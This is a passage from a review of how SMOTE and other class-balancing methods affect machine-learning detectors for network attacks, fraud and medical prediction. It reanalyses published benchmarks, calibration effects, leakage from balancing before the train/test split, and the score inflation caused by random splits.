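Balancing is especially well suited to raising the G-mean. Intharah and colleagues describe a simple case in which the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width. The G-mean is then highest when the threshold is midway between the two averages, which is where a detector trained on balanced data puts it. Of the 71 studies, 41 report the G-mean, more than any other measure. The G-mean doesn't include precision, so the false alarms that overwhelm analysts when attacks are rare hardly lower it.

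Two methods that need less computation than SMOTE move the decision threshold without creating synthetic records. One is class weighting, which penalizes errors on rare classes more heavily during training. The usual weight is w = N / (C × N_c), where N is the number of records, C the number of classes and N_c the number of records in the class. With 50 attacks among 1,000 flows, an attack has a weight of 10 and a benign flow about 0.53, so missing one attack is penalized as much as 19 false alarms. For most models, this has about the same effect as including each attack 19 times in the training data.

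The other method is to train on the original data and then choose the threshold on validation data. An operator can set the threshold from costs. If a missed attack costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the estimated probability of an attack, an alarm is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means p is above F / (F + M). If a missed attack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. An operator who can investigate only 100 alarms a day can instead choose the threshold that produces 100. Balancing to 1:1 sets the threshold according to the dataset's class mix, regardless of costs or how many alarms the operator can investigate.

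A gain from SMOTE is evidence of a better detector only if it exceeds the gains from using class weights and from moving the decision threshold. Few researchers make this comparison; of the 71 studies, one included class weights and three included a moved threshold.

### SMOTE against no balancing

Intharah and colleagues ran this comparison on public two-class datasets, most of them small and not about security. They trained six kinds of model, and SMOTE ran on 106 of the datasets, which gives 636 pairs of dataset and model. They resampled only the training part of each split.

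| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE beat no balancing |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE gives a large gain on scores that depend on a threshold and no gain on other scores. The table compares it with methods that need less computation, for the two strongest models, random forests and gradient boosting. Each entry gives a method's median difference from SMOTE, with the random forest result first. A positive number means that the method did better than SMOTE.

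| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 | −0.046 / −0.042 |
| Class weights | 0.000 / −0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 | +0.002 / −0.001 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 | +0.039 / +0.040 |

The tuned threshold did better partly because the researchers chose it to maximise the G-mean. Still, SMOTE captured only about half of the gain available from moving the threshold. A real forest does not learn the balanced odds perfectly. If the synthetic attacks are close to the real ones, they barely change the forest's scores elsewhere.

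These are medians, and SMOTE helped on some datasets. In a rerun on 30 groups of related tasks, SMOTE raised the PR-AUC of gradient boosting by more than 0.01 in 10 groups and lowered it by more than 0.01 in 5, compared with no balancing. SMOTE is therefore worth trying, but a researcher can't assume that it will help. It lowered the median PR-AUC by 0.032 for TabPFN, a stronger model pre-trained on a very large number of artificial tables.

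Sakho and colleagues reached a similar result with 13 datasets and ten ways of balancing, including two generative models. Judged by PR-AUC with random forests, no balancing was best on 11 of the 13. Some form of balancing clearly won in six cases: the other two datasets, and four from which the researchers had removed rare examples to make the imbalance more severe. Three of the six show how mixed the results were:

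| Dataset (share of rare class) | No balancing | Class weights | SMOTE | Gaussian variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (0.2%) | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| Phoneme (1%) | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| California housing (1%) | 0.298 | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.322 |

Of the six datasets, only the card payments are security data, and there SMOTE did no better than no balancing. Copying the frauds did best, with a PR-AUC of 0.787. On the housing data, SMOTE lowered the PR-AUC by almost a fifth. The Gaussian variant did best on average across all six, but Sakho and colleagues designed it, and it did worse than no balancing on the card payments.

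Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, tested more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that none was best on all of them. The results depended on the size and type of the data.

### The Cisco benchmark

The strongest evidence for SMOTE in security comes from Haluška and colleagues, who compared 16 balancing methods with no balancing on 23 datasets. For each dataset, an automatic system chose and tuned a model from a list of algorithms to maximize ROC-AUC. All the reported measures cover a range of thresholds. The researchers turned off the system's class-weighting option, so the comparison did not include class weighting.

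They concluded that SMOTE brought the largest gains and that its more complicated variants added little. Leaving the data unbalanced beat many of the 16 methods. Oversampling generally beat undersampling, which fits their view that removing benign records loses information.

Six of the datasets concern security: CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15, malicious PDF files, the EMBER collection of Windows programs, and two tables of nodes in a network graph. Both graph tables have 394 benign and 154 malicious nodes, so they are probably two descriptions of one dataset. The table shows the average rank of some methods on these six datasets, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

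| Method | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | Partial ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| SMOTE | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| SVM-SMOTE (a variant) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Copying attacks at random | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Deleting benign records at random | 11.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Tomek Links (deletes benign records that are closest to an attack) | 7.3 | 8.8 | 12.2 |

The main evidence for SMOTE is the partial ROC-AUC in the last column. It counts only the part of the curve with low false-positive rates, which Haluška and colleagues consider the most relevant in practice. They set the limit at the rate where false alarms equal the number of attacks, which is about 2.4% in their version of CIC-IDS2017, with 41 benign flows per attack.

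PR-AUC depends mostly on the same part of the ranking as partial ROC-AUC, so the two measures should roughly agree. But no balancing ranks near the top by PR-AUC and near the bottom by partial ROC-AUC, while random deletion does the reverse. Across all 23 datasets, every method that evens out the class sizes, either by adding attacks or by deleting, selecting or merging benign records to a set number, ranks between 3.5 and 7.1 by partial ROC-AUC. No balancing and the methods that only trim selected benign records rank 9 or worse. This pattern would be expected if the measure depended on the threshold, which partial ROC-AUC should not. The paper does not explain the reversal, which could come from how the scores or the area were calculated.

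The researchers also tried only one configuration without balancing, compared with four of SMOTE and 16 of Borderline-SMOTE. If they ranked each method by its best result on the test set, as they did when comparing SMOTE's variants with one another, SMOTE had an advantage over no balancing. When two methods are equally good and their results are noisy, the best of four runs with one beats a single run with the other 80% of the time.

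On EMBER, however, randomly deleting benign programs ranked first on the partial measure and SMOTE ranked twelfth. Haluška and colleagues suggest that EMBER's many features make nearest neighbours less meaningful. They still advise against deleting benign files from the training data of a working malware detector, which needs a vast number of them to reach a very low false-positive rate. The benchmark's security data has at most 41 benign records per attack, so it also cannot show how SMOTE performs at one attack per 100,000 records.

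### Two studies of network attacks

Mogollón Gutiérrez et al. tested 15 combinations, each pairing SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE or ADASYN with one of five ways of deleting records. They used the reduced version of UNSW-NB15, with one detector for each of the ten classes and a second stage that combined the detectors. Nine of the 15 combinations did better than no balancing. The best, SMOTE with repeated removal of records whose class differs from that of their neighbours, raised F1 from 0.754 to 0.777.

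The gain came mostly from the deletion. Three of the five deletion methods scored higher than no balancing whichever oversampler they were paired with, and the other two always scored lower. Replacing SMOTE with Borderline-SMOTE or ADASYN in the best combination changed F1 by at most 0.003. Reported recall equals accuracy in every row, so the scores are evidently averages weighted by class size, in which rare attacks have little effect.

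For worms, the rarest attack, the best detector trained without balancing had a macro-F1 of 0.750, and the best one trained with balancing had 0.725. Random deletion cut the score to 0.489. SMOTE created no worms here, because the study balanced the training data for each detector by reducing the other nine classes to the size of the target class. With 130 worms in the training data, the detector had about 130 other flows to learn from. The loss came from deleting almost all of the benign traffic, not from interpolation.

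The four model types were naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and single decision trees. The study tested neither class weights nor a tuned threshold, so the improvement could come from the shift in threshold that balancing usually causes.

*ST-GAT* compared class weighting with two other treatments of the rare classes, training a neural network with three random seeds for each. The network classifies windows of 20 consecutive flows from CIC-IDS2018. Class weights gave a macro-F1 of 96.65%. A method that compares each window with an average example of every class gave 95.43%. Balanced sampling, which draws rare windows repeatedly and benign ones seldom, gave 94.37%. Balanced sampling also came last with a different network, scoring 93.45% against 96.40% for class weights.

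The 2.3-point difference in average F1 between balanced sampling and class weights could come almost entirely from one test window. The test set has only three windows of the Slowloris attack, and missing one would cut the F1 for that class from 1 to 0.8 and the average over ten classes by two points. The standard deviation over three seeds was 1.5 points for balanced sampling and 0.9 for class weights. The balanced sampler repeats real windows instead of interpolating between them, so the result is weak evidence about SMOTE. The comparison also left out a network trained without any treatment for imbalance, so it does not show whether class weights helped.

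### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about SMOTE comes from which models were tested. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács, who ran 85 oversamplers on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. ROC-AUC measures ranking, so these gains did not come just from a shifted threshold. But Kovács tested no strong ensemble such as a random forest. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested strong ensembles in 2022 and found that balancing helped only weak models.

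This could happen because a fully grown decision tree gives nearly every record a score of exactly 0 or 1, so its scores barely rank the records. Synthetic attacks fill some of the space between the real ones, and the tree detects more attacks in that space. A random forest already produces graded scores without synthetic data because it averages hundreds of different trees.

Most of the remaining differences between studies come from the measure and threshold they use. Studies that report recall, G-mean or F1 at a threshold of 0.5 usually find that SMOTE helps, while those that report PR-AUC for a strong model usually find little or no gain. The Cisco benchmark also found little or no gain in PR-AUC, but it did find an improvement in partial ROC-AUC, and it remains the main evidence that SMOTE can help strong models on security data.

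### Why balanced training overstates risk

For the same reason that it moves the threshold, balancing distorts the probabilities that some operators use to decide which alarms to investigate first. Suppose that researchers undersample by keeping each benign record with probability β. Each kind of record then has 1/β times the true odds of being an attack. If p_s is the probability that a detector learns from the reduced data, the true probability p satisfies

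p / (1 − p) = β × p_s / (1 − p_s)

and solving for p gives

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

With 950 benign flows and 50 attacks, balancing keeps 50 of the 950 benign flows, so β is about 0.053. A flow with a score of 0.9 then has a true probability of 0.32 of being an attack. The formula, from a 2015 paper on undersampling by Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, is the earlier conversion of a probability to another base rate, written in terms of β. It keeps the order of the scores, so ROC-AUC and PR-AUC stay the same.

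Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the distortion in random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, none from security. Liu used expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into ten bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and finding the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of records that are positive. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of records in each bin.

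| Treatment | Calibration error | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.606 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.585 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.511 |

Undersampling had the best F1 and by far the worst probabilities. Calibration suffered most on a dataset with 70 common records per rare one, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 records, because a control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But such a sample is itself undersampled, so the control cannot separate the effect of the small size from the effect of balancing. An error of 0.395 where only 1.4% of records are positive implies an average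 prediction of roughly 0.4. With β = 1/70, the formula turns a score of 0.4 into 0.009, so it would probably have removed most of the error.

SMOTE did less damage, but Liu found that the correction formula does not repair the damage it did. Random undersampling changes only how common the classes are, while SMOTE also changes where the attacks lie. If SMOTE puts half as many points near the edge of the attack region as the real distribution would, a flow there with a true attack probability of 0.32 would get 0.19 after the correction. In a gap between two groups of attacks, where SMOTE has put points but no real attack occurs, the corrected probability would be too high. The single number β cannot correct both errors because they go in opposite directions.

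Recalibration instead learns from data how to turn scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to records that the model has not trained on and that keep their real class mix. Isotonic regression does the same with a rising step function. After SMOTE, Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.021 and isotonic regression to 0.025, both below the error of the untreated models.

That comparison favours SMOTE, however, because Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models. Before any resampling, gradient boosting had a calibration error of 0.082, against 0.023 for the random forest, so recalibration probably corrected much miscalibration that came from boosting itself. Liu reports that the recalibrated SMOTE models had a ROC-AUC 0.002 below the untreated models and 0.019 below SMOTE alone, which cancels SMOTE's gain. Their PR-AUC and F1 were also lower than those of the untreated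 models. Part of the loss arose because Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration.

Medical researchers have studied the problem more closely, and Intharah and colleagues review their work. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that undersampling, copying rare cases and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of a rare outcome, without raising ROC-AUC. Moving the classification threshold improved the balance between false positives and false negatives just as much. Carriero and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of model in simulations and found that recalibration could not always correct the distorted risk estimates.

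## Filling in or balancing before the data are split

When researchers apply SMOTE only to the training set, they may shift the threshold and distort the probabilities, but they still test the detector on real records. If they fill in or balance the whole table first and split it afterwards, the test itself is flawed. Both procedures use the same steps in a different order:

| Step | Sound order | Faulty order |
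|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the real records into training and test sets | Calculate fill values and scaling factors from all records |
| 2 | Calculate fill values and scaling factors from the training set and apply them to both sets | Add synthetic attacks until the classes are equal |
| 3 | Add synthetic attacks to the training set | Split the enlarged table into training and test sets |
| 4 | Train the detector and score it on real records | Train the detector and score it on real and synthetic records |

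Filling in or balancing the data before the split can inflate a score in two ways. Information about test records gets into the training set, and synthetic attacks get into the test set, where they also change the class mix. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, call the problem synthesis leakage and note that some forms of undersampling also cause it. Cluster Centroids, for example, can add averages to the training set that were computed partly from test records.

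### How test records reach the training set

SMOTE places each new attack on the line between two real ones, its parents. Suppose a share t of all records later goes into the test set. Each parent stays in the training set with probability 1 − t, so both do with probability (1 − t)². The chance that at least one parent of a synthetic training point is a test record is therefore

1 − (1 − t)²

This is 36% if 20% of the records go into the test set and 51% if 30% do. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured 36.6% on a table of telecom customers with 20% held out.

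This share understates the problem because many synthetic training points can be built partly from the same test attack. With R benign records per attack, SMOTE creates R − 1 new points for every real attack. Each point has two parents, so a real attack is on average a parent of 2(R − 1) points, of which a share 1 − t goes into the training set. With 19 benign flows per attack and a fifth held out, about 29 training points are built partly from each test attack, all labelled "attack". A detector that only memorizes the positions of its training attacks will therefore flag the test attack too. A smaller test set doesn't help. Holding out a tenth lowers the share of synthetic training points with a parent in the test set to 19%, but raises the number built partly from each test attack to about 32.

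In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) used random data to show how much balancing before the split can inflate results. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% positive, so the expected ROC-AUC on new points is 0.5. A classifier reached 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before it.

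Plain copies also inflate scores. Apicella and colleagues built a series of artificial datasets, each reusing some records from the earlier ones, and trained a small neural network on the growing collection. The more records the datasets reused, the more the network's cross-validated accuracy exceeded its accuracy when they removed the repeated records from the test data.

### Why some steps leak little

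The amount of test information a step leaks into training depends largely on how much a single test record can influence a training record, and on whether the test record's label is carried over too.

| Step applied to all records | What it puts into a training record | Average weight of one contributing test record |
|---|---|---|
| Filling with the mean of 100,000 values | One number in each gap | 1/100,000 |
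| Filling from five nearest neighbours | One number in each gap | 1/5 |
| SMOTE | A complete attack with its label | 1/2 |
| Copying | A complete attack with its label | 1 |

A mean or standard deviation over a large table barely changes when the test records are left out, and it doesn't reveal the values of any one of them. Roy tested the effect of scaling separately by scaling all records before the split but applying SMOTE only to the training set. Average F1 was 0.5745, compared with 0.5744 when the split came first. However, eight of the ten models were decision trees or groups of trees, which are hardly affected by rescaling a column.

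Min–max scaling, which maps the smallest value of a column to 0 and the largest to 1, is more sensitive because one record can set the range. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses it as its example of leakage. Suppose the largest transfer in the training set is 100 megabytes and the test set contains a 500-megabyte data theft. If the scaler is fitted to all records, the theft gets a value of 1 and the training flows stay below 0.2. In use, the scaler would be fitted only to past traffic and would give the theft a value of 5, which the detector was neither trained nor tested on. Scaling before the split therefore hides a weakness, even though it reveals no labels.

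The evidence on filling in missing values is also fairly reassuring. In *When to Impute?*, Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020) compared filling before cross-validation with filling separately in each round, without using the outcome to be predicted. Filling first gave somewhat optimistic estimates of R², but the estimates varied less, so on the whole they were closer to the true value on outside data. The models chosen this way performed almost the same as those chosen by filling in each round. The researchers consider filling first valid in certain settings. Their result does not cover filling with class averages, which uses the labels of test records.

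Interpolation over time falls between these cases. If the packets in the gas-pipeline study were shuffled before the 80/20 split, the formula for SMOTE's parents also applies, and about 36% of the interpolated values in the training set depend on at least one reading from a test packet. These values carry no labels, but they can reveal roughly what a neighbouring test packet contained.

### The churn audit

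Roy's audit, published in October 2026, compares the two orders using data on 7,043 customers of a fictional telecom company, 1,869 of whom left. Roy trained ten kinds of model on 15 random splits, with nearly all settings at their defaults. For each order, Roy handled the imbalance once with SMOTE, which adds synthetic records, and once with class weights, which add none.

| Treatment | F1, sound order | F1, faulty order | Accuracy, sound order | Accuracy, faulty order |
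|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.579 | 0.839 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| Class weights | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.766 | 0.767 |

Class weighting creates no records, so the order of the steps can affect its results only through scaling. Roy's main figure, an F1 inflation of 13.1 points, averages the results for class weighting and SMOTE. For SMOTE alone, the inflation was 26 points, ranging from 15 for logistic regression to 30 for a neural network.

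Part of this gain comes from the change in class mix, not from leakage. Balancing before the split raised the share of churners in the test set from 27% to 50%, and F1 rises with that share. It also made about 64% of the churners in the test set synthetic. When the data are split first, the accuracy and F1 in the table imply a recall of about 60% and a false-positive rate of about 17%. The same rates on a balanced test set would give an F1 of 0.68. So roughly 10 of the 26 points gained in F1 come from the class mix, and the other 16 from leakage and from synthetic churners that are easier to recognise than real ones.

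How much each cause contributes depends on the model. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives an F1 of about 0.77 on a balanced test set, and Roy measured 0.78 with the faulty order. Nearly all of its gain therefore comes from the class mix, which makes sense because a model that draws a single straight boundary can't memorise individual customers. Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest, can memorise them. It would have an F1 of about 0.64 on a balanced test set but scored 0.86 with the faulty order, so the class mix doesn't explain about 22 of the 30 points it gained.

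Roy repeated the experiment on customers of an Iranian telecom company and of a bank. SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 12.7 points on the telecom data and 30.5 on the bank data, while class weights raised it by 0.05 points or less. Roy concludes that the Iranian result matches the first one to within 0.4 points, but this compares it with the averaged 13.1 points. If the Iranian figure is for SMOTE alone, as Roy's text says, it is only half of the comparable 26. Roy also concludes that the inflation grows with the imbalance, but the Iranian data are more unbalanced than the bank data and show less inflation. SMOTE before the split inflated F1 on all three datasets, but the size of the inflation is hard to predict.

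Published accuracies on the first dataset go up to 99%. Roy did not reproduce those studies and does not attribute their results to this fault.

### The preterm-birth studies

The best-documented case is medical. A public database contains 300 recordings of the uterus's electrical activity during pregnancy, 262 from women who gave birth at term and 38 from women who gave birth early. Many studies reported near-perfect predictions of early birth from these recordings. Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies that used the data and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting it.

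They rebuilt all 11, which meant programming more than fifty features, and ran each both with oversampling before the split and with oversampling after it. Where a paper left out a detail, they chose the option most favourable to that paper. The table shows ROC-AUC for the six studies that reported it on the full set of recordings.

| Model and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling first | Rebuilt, split first | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
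|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost (a boosting method), SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Across all 11 studies, splitting the data before oversampling gave a ROC-AUC between 0.47 and 0.62, close to guessing. The recordings may contain a weak signal, since oversampling after the split raised ROC-AUC by 2 to 11 points. But with only 38 early births, differences of a few points could be chance. ROC-AUC does not depend on the class mix, so balanced test sets alone can't explain the drop in ROC-AUC when the data are split first.

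Not all of the original papers described the order of their steps, so the diagnosis is an inference, but a strong one, because Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published scores only by oversampling before splitting the data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses the same studies to show that such flaws can be detected from the published scores, without rebuilding the models. Intharah and colleagues write that more than 20 preterm-birth studies collapsed in this way, but Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11. The other flawed studies had different problems, such as putting segments of one recording into both the training and test sets.

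Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, use the case as an example in an audit catalogue that the testing company TÜV Austria developed for certifying machine-learning products. The auditors look for the fault by examining how the developers processed the data, because a wrong split is hard to detect in a huge dataset.

### Card fraud

For security, the nearest example is card fraud, but the evidence is weaker than some citations suggest. In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance* (2024), Kabane took the result for balancing before the split from a 2021 paper by other researchers and split the data first in all the new experiments. The models and settings may therefore differ as well as the order, so this is not the controlled comparison that Roy describes. Both studies used XGBoost, and Kabane's data were the card payments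 that Haug and Velarde also used.

| Study and treatment | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper, SMOTE before the split | 99.94% | 100% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Kabane, SMOTE after the split | 93.0% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 99.95% |
| Kabane, no balancing | 96.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% | 99.96% |

In the first row, false alarms were 0.031% of all test records and 0.062% of the detected frauds, so the detected frauds made up half of the test set. In the original data, one payment in 579 is a fraud. At that share, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 74%, and F1 would fall from 99.97% to about 85%. These estimates do not account for leakage.

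Kabane's scores need a correction too. The test set contained about 98 frauds among 57,000 payments. With a precision of 96.5% and a recall of 91.5% on frauds, the model without balancing would have made about 12 errors, for an accuracy of 99.98%. The reported accuracy of 99.96% means about 23 errors. The difference would be explained if Kabane averaged the scores for frauds with the almost perfect scores for legitimate payments. F1 on frauds alone would then be about 88% without balancing and 85% with SMOTE, a difference of about three frauds. The near-perfect model from 2021 is therefore probably no better than an ordinary one.

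*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes balancing the data before splitting them as the most common fault in the card-fraud literature. The paper deliberately repeats this fault with a simple neural network, which was expected to outscore many published methods.

### Network attacks

The measured comparisons of balancing before and after the split concern births, customers and card payments, though the card-payment comparison is less clean. For network attacks, *On the impact of network data balancing in cybersecurity applications* (Pawlicki, Choraś and colleagues, 2020) split the data before balancing. It tested several ways of balancing CIC-IDS2017 and scored all of them on the same 218,024 flows in their original mix. A random forest had a macro F1 of 0.96 without balancing and 0.91 with Borderline-SMOTE.

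Much of that loss came from one attack class, flows from machines that a bot program controls:

| Random forest on 196 bot flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

With Borderline-SMOTE, the forest found nearly all the bot flows but labelled about 940 (0.43%) of the other flows as bots. If the test set had contained as many bot flows as other flows, precision would have been 99.6% and F1 0.99. A researcher who balanced the data before the split could therefore have reported that F1, even without leakage, for a forest that scores 0.30 on the original mix.

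For the rarest attacks, balancing before the split would make almost all the test examples synthetic. The data that Pawlicki and colleagues used contain about 1.6 million benign flows and 11 flows of Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory. If they had raised every class to the size of the benign class before holding out a tenth for testing, the test set would have contained about 162,000 Heartbleed flows, of which on average one would have been real.

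Balancing before the split probably inflates scores less for common attacks. Floods and port scans produce near-identical flows, which a detector can memorise under a random split even without SMOTE, so its scores on them are already near 1. Inflated scores on a few rare classes could still raise the macro average substantially.

### How often researchers make the mistake

Intharah and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common the fault is. Their literature search found 14,738 papers that apply existing resampling methods to a practical problem. They drew 100 at random from each of three periods and tried to read the first 50 from each period in full. They obtained 116 of these 150 texts, of which 110 were genuine applications.

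AI models coded the papers using the researchers' written rules. Separate sessions coded every paper again without seeing the first result. The two codings of the full texts agreed on 96.4% of the items about safeguards. Another session settled the disagreements. The researchers checked 86 of the final codes, including every change that could affect a reported count, and found no errors.

| Period | Papers read | Resampled before the split | Resampled the training set only | Not stated |
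|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 29 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 42 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| Since 2024 | 39 | 13 | 21 | 5 |
| All | 110 | 46 | 41 | 23 |

The 46 papers are 42% of the sample. Weighting each period by its number of papers lowers the estimate to 37% (95% interval 26% to 48%), because three quarters of the 14,738 papers appeared since 2024, when the fault was least common in the sample. The true share could be higher if some of the 23 papers that do not state the order also resampled first. Among papers that make the order clear, 53% resampled first. Intharah and colleagues see no trend in the fault itself, although more of the recent papers report resampling only the training data.

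In 46 papers, the researchers scored their models on resampled test data. Only 55 of the 110 papers compared their model with the same model trained without resampling, and two reported PR-AUC.

These figures cover several fields, not only security. Of the 289 applications that Intharah and colleagues could classify from the abstracts, 22 (8%) concerned security, 27 finance and 106 medicine or public health. They do not break down the 110 full texts by field. If security's share is the same there, it accounts for about eight of them, too few for a separate estimate.

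Researchers who develop new resampling methods are not much clearer about their procedure. Of 71 studies and benchmarks of these methods, 34 state that they resampled only the training data and 36 do not say whether they did. The remaining one reports a number of synthetic records which implies that the researchers oversampled the whole dataset before cross-validation.

Intharah and colleagues also searched the medical literature for direct comparisons of the two orders. They found eight, and the faulty order inflated the results in all eight. Researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish, so these comparisons do not show that the fault always matters.

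## Attacks, networks and periods that the dataset lacks

Even when researchers split their data first and balance only the training set, their published score can be far too high. A dataset may contain only one run of an attack, or traffic from one network, apps from one store, or files from one year. A random split divides that run, network, store or year between the training and test sets, so the score mostly measures how well the detector recognises data similar to its training data.

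Suppose one run of a password-guessing tool produces n nearly identical flows, and a random share t of all flows goes into the test set. A test flow from this run has no near-copy in the training set only if the other n − 1 flows are also in the test set, which has probability t^(n−1). With 30% of the data held out, that is 0.8% for a run of five flows and practically zero for a run of thousands. Deleting exact duplicates does not change this much, because flows that differ by a few microseconds remain.

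The remedy is to draw the line between training and test data where the detector will meet something new in use:

| What will be new in use | What to keep out of the training set |
|---|---|
| Another run of a known attack | Whole attack campaigns |
| Another network | A whole dataset or site |
| Another source of files or apps | A whole source |
| A later period | Everything after a certain date |
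| An unknown kind of attack | Whole families of attacks |

Many public datasets have no fixed split between training and test data, as Goldschmidt and Chudá note, so each research team has to choose its own.

### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos first reproduced the scores usually reported. He trained logistic regression, a decision tree, AdaBoost and a random forest on UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, with nearly all settings at their defaults, using shuffled 70/30 splits and ten-fold cross-validation. With the 70/30 split, the random forest reached an F1 of 0.997 at separating attacks from benign traffic on CIC-IDS2017, the same as in an earlier study by other researchers.

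He then trained a model on all attack campaigns but one and tested it on the campaign left out. The datasets do not identify campaigns, so in some cases he used the boundaries between days instead. For this test he used random forests and XGBoost, and he undersampled the benign flows in the training data only. The table shows the best of eight results for each dataset, from two models at four tree depths each.

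| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1, attack or benign | Best F1 when naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.596, and the detector missed more than half of the attack flows. These figures are slightly optimistic, because picking the best of eight results by test score favours lucky ones. The CIC-IDS2018 figure has a larger problem, because Campos reduced that dataset's benign flows from about 13.5 million to 2 million before testing. With all the benign flows in the test data, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.50 and an F1 of about 0.58.

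The score on the corrected data is good, but the data contain one attack flow for every three benign flows. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. If only one flow in 1,000 were an attack, about 22% of the alarms would be real attacks.

On the corrected data, XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.949 with trees of depth 3 to 0.863 with depth 10. This fits memorisation, since deeper trees can learn more detail about the campaigns in the training set, and that detail did not help with a new campaign. A researcher who chose the tree depth using a random split would probably have picked deeper trees, and so a worse detector.

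### An average that hides the rare attacks

On UNSW-NB15, the choice of average can conceal a classifier's failure. With whole parts of the dataset held out, Campos's random forest separated attacks from benign flows with a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. When the task was to classify each flow as benign or as one of nine attacks, its weighted recall was 80.5% but its balanced accuracy was 38.2%.

Weighted recall equals accuracy, and benign flows are 87.4% of this dataset, so a detector that called every flow benign would score 87.4%, higher than the forest. Its balanced accuracy, here the mean recall over the ten classes, would be 10%. The forest did consistently well only on benign traffic and on "Generic", by far the largest attack class. If it caught nearly all of the Generic flows, it must have labelled about a fifth of the benign flows as attacks, and its average recall on the other eight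 attack classes was about 25%. It labelled many denial-of-service and shellcode flows as "Exploits".

The 99.3% result does not show that the detector would recognise these attacks elsewhere. Campos divided the dataset into four parts, each containing all nine kinds of attack, and the same commercial traffic generator probably produced them all. The held-out part therefore contains little that the other three lack.

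Campos also trained a separate detector for each kind of attack. On UNSW-NB15, all but one had a recall above 95%. On CIC-IDS2018, the detector for DDoS floods found 68.4% of them, against 0.2% for the single model that classified every kind of attack. But the separate detector's precision was 50.3%, which by the dataset's counts means it also flagged about a quarter of all other flows.

The CIC-IDS2018 model also detected a suspiciously high share of cross-site scripting attacks, a rare type in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. The script is in the traffic's content, which flow features do not record. Campos suspects the model learned some trace of how the testbed ran the attack, such as the timing of the packets.

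### What the held-out test makes too hard

The drop from 0.997 to 0.596 does not isolate the effect of leakage, because Campos changed the models' settings and the class mix of the training data along with the split. Part of the drop could come from shallower trees or undersampling. The held-out test also contains attacks that the detector had little or no chance to learn from the training set.

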